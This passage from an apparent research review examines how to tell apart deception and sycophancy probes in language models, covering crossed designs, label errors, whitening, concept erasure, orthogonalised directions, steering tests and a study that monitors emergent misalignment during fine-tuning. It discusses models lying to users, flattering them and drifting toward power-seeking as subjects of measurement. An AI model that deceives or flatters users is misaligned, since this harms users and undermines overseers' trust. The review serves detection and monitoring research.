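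Finding conversations for each cell is the hard part. Suppose a user insists on a wrong date for a battle. A model that knows the right date but agrees with the user is both deceptive and sycophantic, and one that corrects the user is neither. A model that corrects the user but falsely claims to have checked an encyclopaedia is deceptive but not sycophantic. One that replies "I have a different date, but let's use yours" defers to the user without deceiving them. Researchers can write examples for rare cells, as Devbunova did by rewriting chat prompts as test questions, but these may differ from natural examples in other ways. Ideally, topic, length and format should be similar in all four cells.

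### Errors in the labels

Errors in the behaviour labels make the split less accurate. Suppose a judge gets each label wrong 10% of the time, independently and at random. In the coupled-behaviours example, a conversation labelled sycophantic is then more likely to be truly sycophantic if it is also labelled deceptive. With the sycophancy label held fixed, the mean sycophancy score is 0.32 higher for conversations labelled deceptive, so a perfectly specific probe appears to have a cross-response. In the cross-response example, the same errors leave some real variation in deception within each cell, which raises the within-behaviour correlation from 0 to 0.14.

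Random errors also reduce the correlation between the labels, from 0.5 to 0.32 in the coupled-behaviours example. A second, independent judge makes it possible to correct for this. If r_obs is the observed correlation between the two behaviours' labels, and R_D and R_S are the correlations between the two judges' labels for each behaviour, then the corrected correlation is

$$r=\frac{r_{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{R_D R_S}}$$

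With 10% errors, the judges' labels correlate at 0.64, and dividing the observed correlation of 0.32 by 0.64 recovers the true correlation of 0.5. The correction fails if both judges tend to rate unpleasant replies worse on every trait, because their errors are then not independent.

Two measurements can also share errors when they use the same examples. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect in a new setting correlated with the effect of the vector built for that setting, at 0.87 across kinds of hint and 0.97 across datasets. But they measured both effects using the same questions and unsteered answers, so chance errors in those answers affected both. When they measured the two effects on different halves of the questions, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.75. They attribute the remaining gap from 1 to noise in the smaller samples. Correcting for that noise gave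 correlations consistent with 1, though the estimate for hints was imprecise. The equivalent precaution for probes is to train them on separate examples and correlate their scores on conversations not used to train either.

### Clustered conversations and confidence intervals

Conversations about the same topic, or variants of one prompt, don't count as independent observations. Suppose there are 400 conversations, with 20 on each of 20 topics. The correlation depends on the product of the two standardised scores for each conversation. If these products correlate at 0.3 within a topic, the effective sample size is

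$$\frac{400}{1+19\times0.3}\approx60$$

The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.6 would be 0.53 to 0.66 with 400 independent conversations, but it is about 0.41 to 0.74 with an effective sample of 60. One can estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole topics with replacement and recomputing the correlation each time, though with only twenty topics the estimate would be rough.

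Trials on the same topic also need to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, a probe can rely on features of passages it was trained on and look more accurate than it is. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) avoids this by grouping trials by passage in cross-validation.

A probe's direction depends on the topics used to train it. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split the topics in half and compared the directions fitted to the two halves. For English text in one model, using activations at the last token, the agreement between halves was 0.86 for differences of means and 0.52 for logistic probes. For Yoruba, it was 0.11 and −0.02. The comparison may favour differences of means, because the layers were not chosen for the stability of the logistic probes. If two probes for the same concept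 agree at only 0.52, a cosine of 0.3 between probes for different concepts is hard to interpret. An interval that treats the probes as fixed ignores this variation, so a full analysis would also resample the training topics and refit both probes.

A crossed design doesn't need to be large to separate the three pure mechanisms, provided the conversations are independent and the labels are accurate. With 25 conversations per cell, the confidence interval is about 0.33 to 0.64 for a within-behaviour correlation of 0.5, and about 0.7 to 1.5 for a cross-response of 1.07. Estimating how much each mechanism contributes to a mixture takes many more conversations.

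### When one combination never occurs

Sycophancy without deception may be so rare that a dataset contains no examples of it. The other three cells still give the within-behaviour correlation. Comparing deceptive with honest conversations among the candid ones shows whether the sycophancy probe responds to deception, and comparing sycophantic with candid conversations among the deceptive ones shows whether the deception probe responds to sycophancy. The three cells can't show whether these responses would be the same in the missing combination. A regression will still predict the mean scores for that combination, but only by assuming that the effects are additive.

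If every deceptive conversation is sycophantic and every honest one is candid, the design has only two cells and the two labels are identical, as on Jayabahu's ally trials. No analysis can then separate the responses to the two behaviours. The within-behaviour correlation can still be calculated, but the rest of the covariance could come from either behaviour. A few examples of a missing combination are better than none, but the mean of five conversations with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard error of 0.45.

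Sometimes a definition rules out a combination. If sycophancy is defined to include deceiving the user, a reply can't be both sycophantic and honest, and writing examples for that cell would mean changing the definition. It makes more sense to treat sycophancy as a kind of deception and test whether the sycophancy probe can distinguish sycophantic lies from other lies.

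## Corrections that remove shared variance

A crossed design needs conversations labelled for both behaviours, which are often unavailable. The alternative is to subtract a shared component from the activations, scores or probe directions and treat the remaining correlation as real. These corrections remove variance based on where it lies or what it correlates with, regardless of its cause, so a correlation that disappears was not necessarily an artefact.

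### Centring

Subtracting the average activation from every activation doesn't change the score correlation, but subtracting a separate average for each group of conversations does:

$$h'=h-\bar h_g$$

Here h̄_g is the average over group g, such as all conversations about code. The correction removes every difference between the groups, including behavioural ones, and keeps whatever varies within them. If most of the lies are in conversations about code, it also removes much of the difference between lying and honesty.

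Centring a set of probe directions is riskier. It subtracts their average from each one to remove what they have in common, but the centred directions then sum to zero, which forces some of their cosines to be negative. If k centred directions have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(k − 1), which is about −0.17 for seven directions and −1 for two. Centring therefore turns even two nearly identical directions into exact opposites.

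### Removing top principal components

To remove the k directions with the most variance, one puts them in the columns of a matrix U and computes

$$h'=h-UU^\top(h-\bar h)$$

Removing principal directions from the probe weights gives the same scores as removing them from the activations, apart from a constant. If a_i and b_i are the two probes' weights on principal direction i, and λ_i is the variance along it, the covariance of the corrected scores is the sum of λ_i a_i b_i over the remaining directions. The correction therefore doesn't remove anything the probes share in those directions.

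The corrected correlation can differ greatly from the original. In the earlier example with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and variances 9 and 1, the score correlation was 0.8. Removing the first coordinate changes it to −1, because the probes give the second coordinate opposite weights. But the second coordinate supplied only a tenth of each score's variance, so the −1 describes only a small part of what the probes measured. A corrected correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how much of each score's variance remains. There is also no rule for choosing k, so it is better to report the correlation for several values of k than for one.

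### Whitening leaves the scores unchanged

Whitening rescales the activations so that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates:

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\bar h)$$

It is tempting to conclude that whitening must remove a correlation caused by a high-variance direction. It doesn't if the probe weights change to match. Let v = Σ^{1/2}w be the weight vector in the new coordinates. Then

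$$v\cdot z=w^\top\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\bar h)=w\cdot(h-\bar h)$$

Subtracting a constant from every conversation's score doesn't change any correlation or AUROC. Neither does an invertible linear change of coordinates, if the probe weights are transformed to match. In whitened coordinates, the ordinary cosine between the two weight vectors equals the Mahalanobis cosine between the original vectors, which is still 0.6.

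Whitening makes a difference only if the weights don't follow the change of coordinates, as the table shows.

| What one does after whitening | Resulting score correlation |
|---|---|
| Transform the old weights to match | The original score correlation |
| Apply the old weights as they are | The direction cosine of the old weights |
| Refit two difference-of-means probes | The correlation between the probes Σ⁻¹δ_a and Σ⁻¹δ_b |
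| Refit two unpenalised linear discriminants | The original score correlation |

The second row follows because whitened activations have the identity matrix as their covariance, so the correlation between two probes' scores equals the cosine between their weight vectors. Whitening the activations without transforming the weights therefore makes probes with orthogonal weights give uncorrelated scores, even if their scores on the original activations are correlated.

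For the third row, let δ be the difference between the class means. Whitening changes δ to Σ^{-1/2}δ, and converting this back to the original coordinates gives the weights Σ⁻¹δ. If Σ comes from the probe's own training data, these are the weights of the linear discriminant, so whitening and refitting replaces the difference-of-means probe with a discriminant. In the earlier example, two probes with a weight of 0.2 on a direction with variance 100 had a correlation of 0.81. If they were difference-of-means probes, refitting would divide those weights by 100 and reduce the correlation to less than 0.001.

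Comparing whitened mean differences has the same effect and requires no fitting. The cosine between Σ^{-1/2}δ_a and Σ^{-1/2}δ_b equals the score correlation in the third row.

### Refitting to avoid spurious features

Refitting after whitening can give a better probe. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, published in September, explain why for logistic probes with a light penalty. When a plane can separate the classes, such a probe approaches the shortest weight vector that separates them by a fixed margin. In whitened coordinates, with a weight of v_k on principal direction k, the squared length of the original vector is

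$$|w|^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A direction with high variance λ_k incurs only a small penalty, so the probe relies on it even when another direction separates the classes more cleanly. Fitting the probe on whitened activations removes this advantage.

One simulation used 1,000 training examples with a genuine feature and a spurious one on five times the scale. The spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 50% in testing. A probe fitted on the raw data relied heavily on the spurious feature and used noise to fit the exceptions. After whitening, the probe was almost perfect on the test data as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. When there are more noise coordinates than examples, the limiting weights derived for these settings are about 0.97 on the genuine feature and 0.02 on the spurious one, measured before its scale is enlarged.

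On real data, Holstege and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-classified combination of label and spurious attribute. Whitening raised this accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on photographs of land birds and water birds, where the background usually matches the bird. It also helped when a probe for blond hair could rely on gender. It made no clear difference when a probe for contradictions between sentences could rely on words such as "not". Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not lie along a high-variance direction, and that detecting contradictions may require information about negation anyway.

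None of these probes measures deception or sycophancy, so the evidence about behaviour probes is indirect. Whitening should reduce the weight of a template that varies a lot within each class, but it could increase the weight of one that varies little. In Kozlowski and colleagues' embeddings, for instance, whitening reduced the agreement with human ratings.

Whitening also requires a good estimate of the covariance. When the simulation had about as many noise coordinates as examples, whitening with the plain sample covariance performed badly because it greatly inflated directions in which the sample barely varied. Holstege and colleagues instead used a shrinkage estimator that adjusts each eigenvalue separately. Probes on language models often have a few thousand coordinates and a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so the same problem applies to them.

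### Covariates and erased concepts

Regression can remove a named covariate c, such as reply length, from a score:

$$s'=s-\beta\,(c-\bar c)$$

Least squares gives the coefficient β. Regressing each coordinate of the activation on c and then scoring the residuals gives the same corrected scores, because the score is a linear function of the activation. The correction does not remove nonlinear effects of c or the effects of covariates left out of the regression.

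Controlling for a covariate removes only part of its effect if the covariate is measured imperfectly. Suppose the user's hostility produces the whole correlation of 0.6 between the deception and sycophancy scores, and a judge's ratings correlate at 0.8 with the true hostility. Controlling for the ratings then leaves a partial correlation of 0.35, which could be mistaken for a link between deception and sycophancy. Controlling for a covariate that the behaviour influences causes the opposite error. If lying makes replies longer, for example, controlling for length also removes some of the variance due to lying.

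Concept erasure removes a labelled property from the activations so that no linear probe can predict it. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for the property, removes its weight direction from the activations, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing. Each round removes one dimension from the activations and may also remove information unrelated to the property.

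LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does it in one step, with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a yes-or-no property with mean difference δ, the formula is

$$h'=h-\delta\,\frac{\delta\cdot\Sigma^{-1}(h-\bar h)}{\delta\cdot\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The fraction is a rescaled score of the property's own linear discriminant. Subtracting that multiple of δ makes the two class means equal, which prevents any linear classifier from detecting the property. Multiplying the formula by a probe's weights shows that LEACE subtracts from each probe score the part predicted by a linear regression on the discriminant's score. So if the erased property is, for example, "the prompt contains a persona instruction", the correlation between the deception and sycophancy scores after erasure is a partial correlation that controls for the discriminant's score for that property.

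Neither method removes nonlinear traces of the property, and both depend on the labels. If every deceptive example has a persona instruction and no honest one does, erasing the instruction also equalises the honest and deceptive means. The deception probe must then fail, as Sahoo and colleagues' reasoning probe did once they removed information about the source dataset.

### Components of neutral text

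The top components of ordinary conversations may include the behaviour of interest. One way to reduce that risk is to find the components in text without the behaviour. Anthropic researchers did this in 2026 for 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several groups have since applied it to open models. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, ran two models on 40 neutral stories and took the top K components that together explained 50% of the variance. They then subtracted each emotion vector's projection onto those components:

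$$v'=v-\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v\cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

Here p_k is the k-th component. The cleaned vectors are perpendicular to the main directions of neutral text, but their scores can still correlate with variation along those directions, because in emotional text, activations along p_k may correlate with activations along directions the formula doesn't remove.

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) tested this correction on Gemma 2 27B, removing the directions that explained 50% of the variance across 500 neutral dialogues. This removed 18% of the raw emotion vectors' variance. It would have removed 50% if emotions varied along the same directions as neutral dialogue and in the same proportions. So most of what distinguishes one emotion from another in this model lies outside the main directions of neutral text.

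Cleaning improves the vectors on some tests but not reliably on others. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared raw and cleaned versions of eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models, using 12,810 neutral examples to clean them. The cleaned directions identified emotions better and were closer to the direction from negative to positive sentiment. Steering along a cleaned positive-minus-negative emotion direction changed the model's sentiment judgements more than steering along any of 50 random directions, but steering along the raw version did not. Cleaning also did not consistently help probes that predicted sentiment from the eight emotion scores. Khan and colleagues warned beforehand that cleaning might discard information about sentiment, and they kept both versions throughout.

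*Reading Between the Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal behaviour, cleaned 23 emotion directions with 250 neutral stories and tested them on 40 new stories per emotion. It reports that the correct emotion ranked 3.9th on average, against 12th by chance. This shows that the directions still detected their own emotions after cleaning. But testing only the cleaned directions can't show whether cleaning helped, because the raw directions might have done as well.

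For deception and sycophancy probes, the neutral text would be honest, candid conversations with the same mix of topics and formats as the conversations being scored. Stories would miss variation that occurs only in chats.

### Orthogonal directions

If two probe directions overlap, one can subtract from the second its projection onto the first:

$$w_b'=w_b-\frac{w_a\cdot w_b}{w_a\cdot w_a}\,w_a$$

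*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) applies this correction to a direction for giving in to unsupported pressure and a direction for changing an answer on good evidence. The correction guarantees a direction cosine of zero, but it can make uncorrelated scores correlate. The earlier probes with weights (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a direction cosine of 0.8, and their scores are uncorrelated when the coordinates have variances of 1 and 9. Making the second probe perpendicular to the first changes its weights to (0.6, −1.8) and gives the scores a correlation of −0.62.

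Uncorrelated scores require the covariance in the formula:

$$w_b'=w_b-\frac{w_a\cdot\Sigma w_b}{w_a\cdot\Sigma w_a}\,w_a$$

Regressing the second probe's score on the first's and keeping the residual makes the correlation zero by construction on the conversations used to fit the regression, so that correlation can't show whether deception and sycophancy are separate.

Perpendicular directions don't guarantee separate behaviours either. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built steering vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, but steering with them moved the behaviours together, along what the paper calls an agency axis.

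Orthogonalising can also weaken the directions. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for each Big Five trait from texts that expressed high or low levels of it. The cosine was 0.68 between openness and extraversion, and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. Making all five directions perpendicular removed the overlap but substantially reduced how well they steered the model, though the paper gives no figure. Bhandari and colleagues therefore orthogonalised only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. If they meant the signed value, only openness and extraversion qualified.

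The loss is unsurprising given their table of cosines. Subtracting everything that openness shares with the other four directions leaves a vector with a cosine of only 0.65 to the original, an angle of about 49 degrees. They suggest that the shared components carry meaning the model needs to respond coherently. That is plausible, but a large change to any direction could weaken steering.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports more success with the same five traits. It trains the probes one after another, each on activations that include the earlier steering, and finds that the resulting directions are nearly perpendicular and allow independent control. Refitting may matter because it can give each probe a new direction for detecting its trait, instead of removing part of an old one.

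Separating directions pair by pair can also miss what a whole group shares. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) removed the parts that one family of steering directions shared with other families. Directions for risk dispositions kept an average of 72% of their effect on the model's self-reports when the study removed their overlap with one other family at a time, but 7% when it removed their overlap with the other families together. For Big Five profiles, the figures were 76% and 33%. A deception probe could likewise overlap only modestly with each of five other probes and still have little left once its overlap with all five is removed.

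Sometimes the training examples contain no separate direction to find. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) plotted examples written to show either warmth or sycophancy. Making the two directions perpendicular made the plot clearer, but the region for warm, candid replies was still almost empty. The paper attributes this to examples that show both traits although they were written to show only one.

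### Seven traits during fine-tuning

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough set of these controls. It applies them to a correlation between changes in a model, where each data point is a fine-tuned model instead of a conversation. The paper covers four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice.

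For each of four models, the study computed directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility, power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations under five system prompts that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it, over 30 questions. The study then fine-tuned every model three times on each of four datasets: insecure code, a mixture with some harmful requests, bad medical advice, and ordinary mathematics. After each of the 48 runs, it averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average had moved along each trait direction.

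One axis explained 78.6% of the variance in the resulting 48 lists of seven numbers. Harmlessness and helpfulness fell along this axis while power-seeking rose. The seven trait directions overlapped, which could make the traits appear to change together. Each model's average absolute cosine between two trait directions was between 0.24 and 0.42, and its largest was between 0.50 and 0.66. The four desirable traits mostly had positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with the other three.

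Overlap between the trait directions can produce a dominant axis by itself. If fine-tuning moved the activations in random directions, the covariance of the seven projections would be proportional to the Gram matrix G of inner products between the trait directions. If those directions were perpendicular, each axis would explain a seventh of the variance (14%). With the reported cosines, the first axis would explain at least 30% in Qwen and 50% in Gemma.

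Nghiem and colleagues therefore applied Gram whitening to each list of changes Δ:

$$\tilde\Delta=G^{-1/2}\Delta$$

Orthogonalizing the seven trait directions expresses a movement in the activations as coordinates along seven perpendicular directions in the same subspace. This corrects for the angles between the trait directions, whereas whitening corrects for uneven variance in the activations.

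They also built a random baseline. In each of 1,000 draws, they replaced every run's movement with one of the same length in a random direction, then projected the replacements onto the original, overlapping trait directions. The table shows the share of variance on the main axis.

| Model | Observed | After Gram whitening | Random baseline, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% |
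| Mistral 7B | 94.4% | 90.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.9% | 89.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 78.0% |
| All four together | 78.6% | 56.9% | 54.5% |

Whitening lowers the pooled figure from 78.6% to 56.9%, so overlap between the traits accounts for a good part of the apparent agreement across models. The paper's main text instead compares the pooled 78.6% with the whitened range of 67.2–98.3%, which is for single models. The baseline applies only to the observed column, because its random movements went through the overlapping directions. Llama's whitened 67.2% is therefore not a failed test against the 68.1% baseline, since a baseline for the whitened figures would probably be lower.

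A further control used the full activations and ignored the traits. The main axis explained 36.9–77.9% of the variance, depending on the model, compared with 12.8–24.2% at the 95th percentile of a random baseline.

These results show that overlap between trait directions is not the only cause of the main axis, most convincingly in Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. The evidence that the movement has one dominant direction is weaker than the baselines suggest, because they treat the 12 runs per model as independent. If the three runs on each dataset end up in nearly the same place, there are only four distinct movements. Four unrelated movements of equal length would put 33% of the variance on the first axis, close to Mistral's 36.9% in the full activations.

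Random directions are also a lenient baseline because fine-tuning may move activations mainly along directions that already have high variance, and difference-of-means directions tend to have weight on those. All seven numbers would then change together even if the traits were unrelated, and Gram whitening wouldn't remove the effect. Drawing the random movements from the activations' covariance would test this. The seven directions could also share a contrast between a normal assistant and a badly behaved one, since their system prompts all follow the same pattern.

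The main axis is also not specific to misalignment. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but not as far. All seven numbers together separate harmful from harmless training better than the main axis alone, which suggests that the smaller differences between traits also matter.

### Over-correction

Removing the main axis from these seven numbers would make the traits look much more independent. But if harmful training really does make a model both less harmless and more power-seeking, removing the axis would also remove that finding. The same can happen with a pair of probes. Suppose each score is the sum of a shared part with variance 1.5 and a separate part with variance 1, so that the scores correlate at 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. In the first case, the shared part reflects the prompt's format, and each separate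 part differs by 1.6 on average between conversations with and without the behaviour its probe measures. In the second, the model flatters whenever it lies, which shifts the shared part by 2.2 on average, and the separate parts are noise. The table shows the effect of removing the shared part in each case, assuming classes of equal size and normal scores within each class.

| | Format drives the shared part | Behaviour drives the shared part |
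|---|---|---|
| Score correlation, before and after | 0.60 and 0 | 0.60 and 0 |
| Deception probe's AUROC, before and after | 0.80 and 0.97 | 0.91 and 0.50 |

The correlations are identical, but the AUROC shows that the correction improved the deception probe in one case and destroyed it in the other.

Real models also differ in whether a correction helps. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along 47 to 52 behaviour directions each in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, and had another model rate the replies on 67 behaviours. They tested how well the cosine between two directions predicted how much steering one behaviour changed the other. The table gives the share of variance explained for behaviours left out of the fit.

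| Cosine | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Top shared component removed | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Whitened | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Whitened, then top component removed | Below 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Removing the top component shared by the directions made the cosine useful in the larger Gemma and nearly useless in Qwen. Whitening helped both Gemma models, but removing the top component afterwards undid the benefit. Ong and colleagues point out that choosing the best version of the cosine requires the measurements it is supposed to predict. Response length may also explain part of the improvement in the larger Gemma, since controlling for it in a smaller analysis reduced the variance explained by the cosine after top-component removal from 0.22 to 0.16.

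Papers that correct a correlation should report it before and after the correction, along with the share of each score's variance that the correction removed and each probe's AUROC for its own property before and after. The AUROCs should come from the same probes as the correlations, without refitting, and from labelled examples not used to fit the correction. A refitted deception probe, for example, may detect deception from other directions and hide that the original probe stopped working.

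A stable AUROC suggests that the correction preserved the deception signal, but doesn't prove it. The activations may represent deception along several directions, and the correction may have removed one that also represents sycophancy. If the AUROC drops from 0.91 to 0.75, the correction probably removed some of the deception signal, and possibly an artefact as well. The corrected correlation can't show how much of each the correction removed.

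## Testing the shared part by intervention

Correcting a correlation can show which directions it depends on, but not whether the model uses them. Steering and ablation can test that. For the deception and sycophancy probes, this means changing the part their directions share, then the part specific to each, and rating the new replies for both lying and flattery.

### Splitting the two directions

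Steering changes activations, so it makes more sense to split the differences between class means into shared and separate parts than to split the probes' weights. A probe's weights can lie mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, and adding such a vector produces activations the model never normally has. In the earlier template example, the mean differences were δ_a = c_a + t and δ_b = c_b + t, where t came from the shared template. The ideal test would add or remove t, c_a and c_b one at a time.

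In practice t is unknown, and two directions aren't enough to estimate it. If the shared part is taken to be their average, the remainders are

$$\delta_a-\tfrac12(\delta_a+\delta_b)=\tfrac12(\delta_a-\delta_b),\qquad \delta_b-\tfrac12(\delta_a+\delta_b)=-\tfrac12(\delta_a-\delta_b)$$

These are exact opposites, so steering towards "specific" deception would be the same as steering away from "specific" sycophancy. A better estimate comes from other data, such as the average mean difference for several unrelated traits that use the same template. Rescaled to length 1, it gives a shared direction g, and each mean difference splits into a part along g and a specific remainder r:

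$$\delta_a=(\delta_a\cdot g)\,g+r_a$$

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies a direction that separates languages, gives formulas for steering along a direction and for ablating it. Applied to g, they are

$$h'=h+\alpha\Delta\,g,\qquad h'=h-\big((h-\mu)\cdot g\big)\,g$$

Δ is the average distance between the two groups along g, so α = 1 moves an activation by one typical difference. μ is the mean activation, so ablation sets the component along g to its average instead of to zero, which preserves any constant offset that later layers rely on. The paper's control is a random vector of the same length, but Luo and colleagues' results suggest that random directions are an easy baseline to beat.

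The table shows what three explanations of the correlation predict, assuming that each specific part does affect its own behaviour.

| Intervention | The shared direction drives both behaviours | The shared direction drives neither | Lying leads to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the shared part | Both increase | No change | No change |
| Add the deception-specific part | Deception increases | Deception increases | Both increase |
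| Add the sycophancy-specific part | Sycophancy increases | Sycophancy increases | Sycophancy increases |

In the last column, the behaviours are linked without any shared direction. For example, a model that has just written a lie might then flatter the user to make the lie more acceptable.

Detecting small cross-effects takes many replies. If a model is sycophantic in about 20% of replies, the difference between two independent sets of 400 has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so a true effect of 5 points would often go undetected. Using the same prompts with and without steering usually reduces the standard error.

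### Why probe scores can't be the outcome

It is tempting to steer along the deception direction and check whether the sycophancy score rises. But adding a vector v to an activation changes the sycophancy score by

$$w_b\cdot(h+v)-w_b\cdot h=w_b\cdot v$$

This follows from arithmetic and would hold even if every later layer were deleted. In the template example, with t of length 1.5 and difference-of-means probes, adding δ_a raises the deception score by 3.25 and the sycophancy score by 2.25, whatever the model then writes. Reading the score at a later layer only partly solves the problem, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward.

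Ablations by Tiwari and colleagues show that a probe's score can be a misleading guide to which features affect the model's answers. They found the features behind their truth probe with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Ablating the features that only the probe relied on shifted its score by 24% but changed 6% of the model's answers. Ablating 16 features that the answer was also sensitive to shifted the score by 5% but changed 13% of answers. The gap in behaviour was smaller when they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, with the first set changing 8.5% of answers and the second 12.2%.

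An intervention may change the model's answers without changing the behaviour of interest. Tiwari and colleagues instructed the model to answer deceptively. When they ablated the 16 features that affected both the probe and the answer, 90 of 800 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy did not increase, so the intervention made the model say "False" more often without making it more honest.

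### A shared direction that predicts behaviour

The strongest evidence that shared geometry can reflect behaviour comes from *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, November 2026). Armstrong studied how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question changes its answer to another, in 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study used 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?"

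Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer, then measured the log-odds ℓ of "Yes" to the second question. The difference is the coupling:

$$\kappa=\ell(q_2\mid\text{Yes})-\ell(q_2\mid\text{No})$$

The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so that token must cause any difference in the second answer. The coupling is a property of the model's output and doesn't depend on a probe.

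For each question, Armstrong subtracted the activation at a "No" answer from the activation at a "Yes" answer. The conversation ended there, so this direction couldn't contain information about a second question. Yet the cosine between two questions' directions predicted their coupling, with a rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.85 depending on the model. After controlling for the similarity of the questions' wording and of the activations just before the answer, the partial correlation was 0.27 to 0.68. In random-weight copies of 12 models, the correlation was below 0.13 in magnitude for ten and was −0.31 and 0.19 for the other two. The relationship therefore comes mostly from training, and similar wording doesn't fully explain it.

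These tests used new entities but not new questions. Each of the four domains has only six questions, which makes 120 distinct ordered pairs of questions in total. The correlations are therefore less certain than they would be with 3,600 independent data points, especially for new questions.

Armstrong then averaged the directions over all questions to get one shared direction per model and ablated it at every token across a band of layers. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, even among pairs grouped by the model's confidence. Ablating a random direction left 75–106% in the instruction-tuned models. Armstrong also split each question's direction into shared and specific parts. Adding a question's whole direction to the "No" conversation at one layer reproduced 13–87% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models, but adding only the specific part reproduced between −3% and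 16%, so most of the effect came from the shared part.

The shared direction may instead represent "yes" and "no" in general. Ablating it during the second question would then weaken anything that influences a yes-or-no answer, including the first answer. Some results support this. Even with the first token left out of the ablation, which made it less damaging, Qwen3-4B kept only 66% of its answers to questions asked alone and Qwen3-1.7B kept 60%. But 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90%, so in most models the ablation did not destroy the ability to answer. A further control would check whether changing "chess" to "football" still affects the second answer as much as before.

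### One direction, different readers

The first answer's effect on the second depends on what the first adds to the activations and on how later layers respond. Armstrong measured this response, called the read gain, by adding a step of fixed size along the shared direction and recording the change in the second answer. The read gain predicted the coupling in 19 of 20 models, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.95. The amount the first question added along the shared direction did not predict it (−0.14 to 0.29).

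Instruction tuning changed how often a step towards "yes" made the second answer less positive, from 0–21% of questions in three base models to 14–49% in their instruction-tuned versions. The number of components involved also varied with model size. The ten most important attention heads accounted for all of the coupling in the smallest instruction-tuned models but only 28–40% in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters.

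In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing the system prompt reversed most of the effects. The first answer shifted the second in the same direction for 12% of pairs when the prompt described a survey respondent, and for 81% when it described a helpful assistant. The cosines predicted the coupling under both prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.54 under the survey prompt and 0.60 under the assistant prompt. A rank correlation depends only on how the pairs are ordered, so it can stay the same while most of the couplings change from negative to positive.

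The cosine between a deception direction and a sycophancy direction therefore can't show whether steering one behaviour will increase or decrease the other. Finding out requires examining the model's replies, possibly under more than one system prompt.

### Steering related forms of sycophancy

Armstrong's questions are far simpler than deception and flattery, but similar tests have been run on forms of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion. It uses double dissociation, a standard from cognitive science in which each of two abilities can be impaired without affecting the other. For each kind of sycophancy, it builds a steering vector from 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations.

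In Gemma-3-12B, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.84, and each changed both kinds of sycophancy about equally. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine was −0.11 and the vectors were more specific. Over the range of strengths tested, the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, and the factual vector changed it by 19. The factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion vector changed it by 11. The cosines therefore predicted which model would show more overlap. But a cosine of −0.11 would suggest almost no transfer in Llama, whereas the actual transfer was a third to a half of the direct effect.

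Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, 2025) steered three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement), agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. They used only questions the model could answer correctly on its own, so agreeing with a false claim came close to lying. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest effect on either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point.

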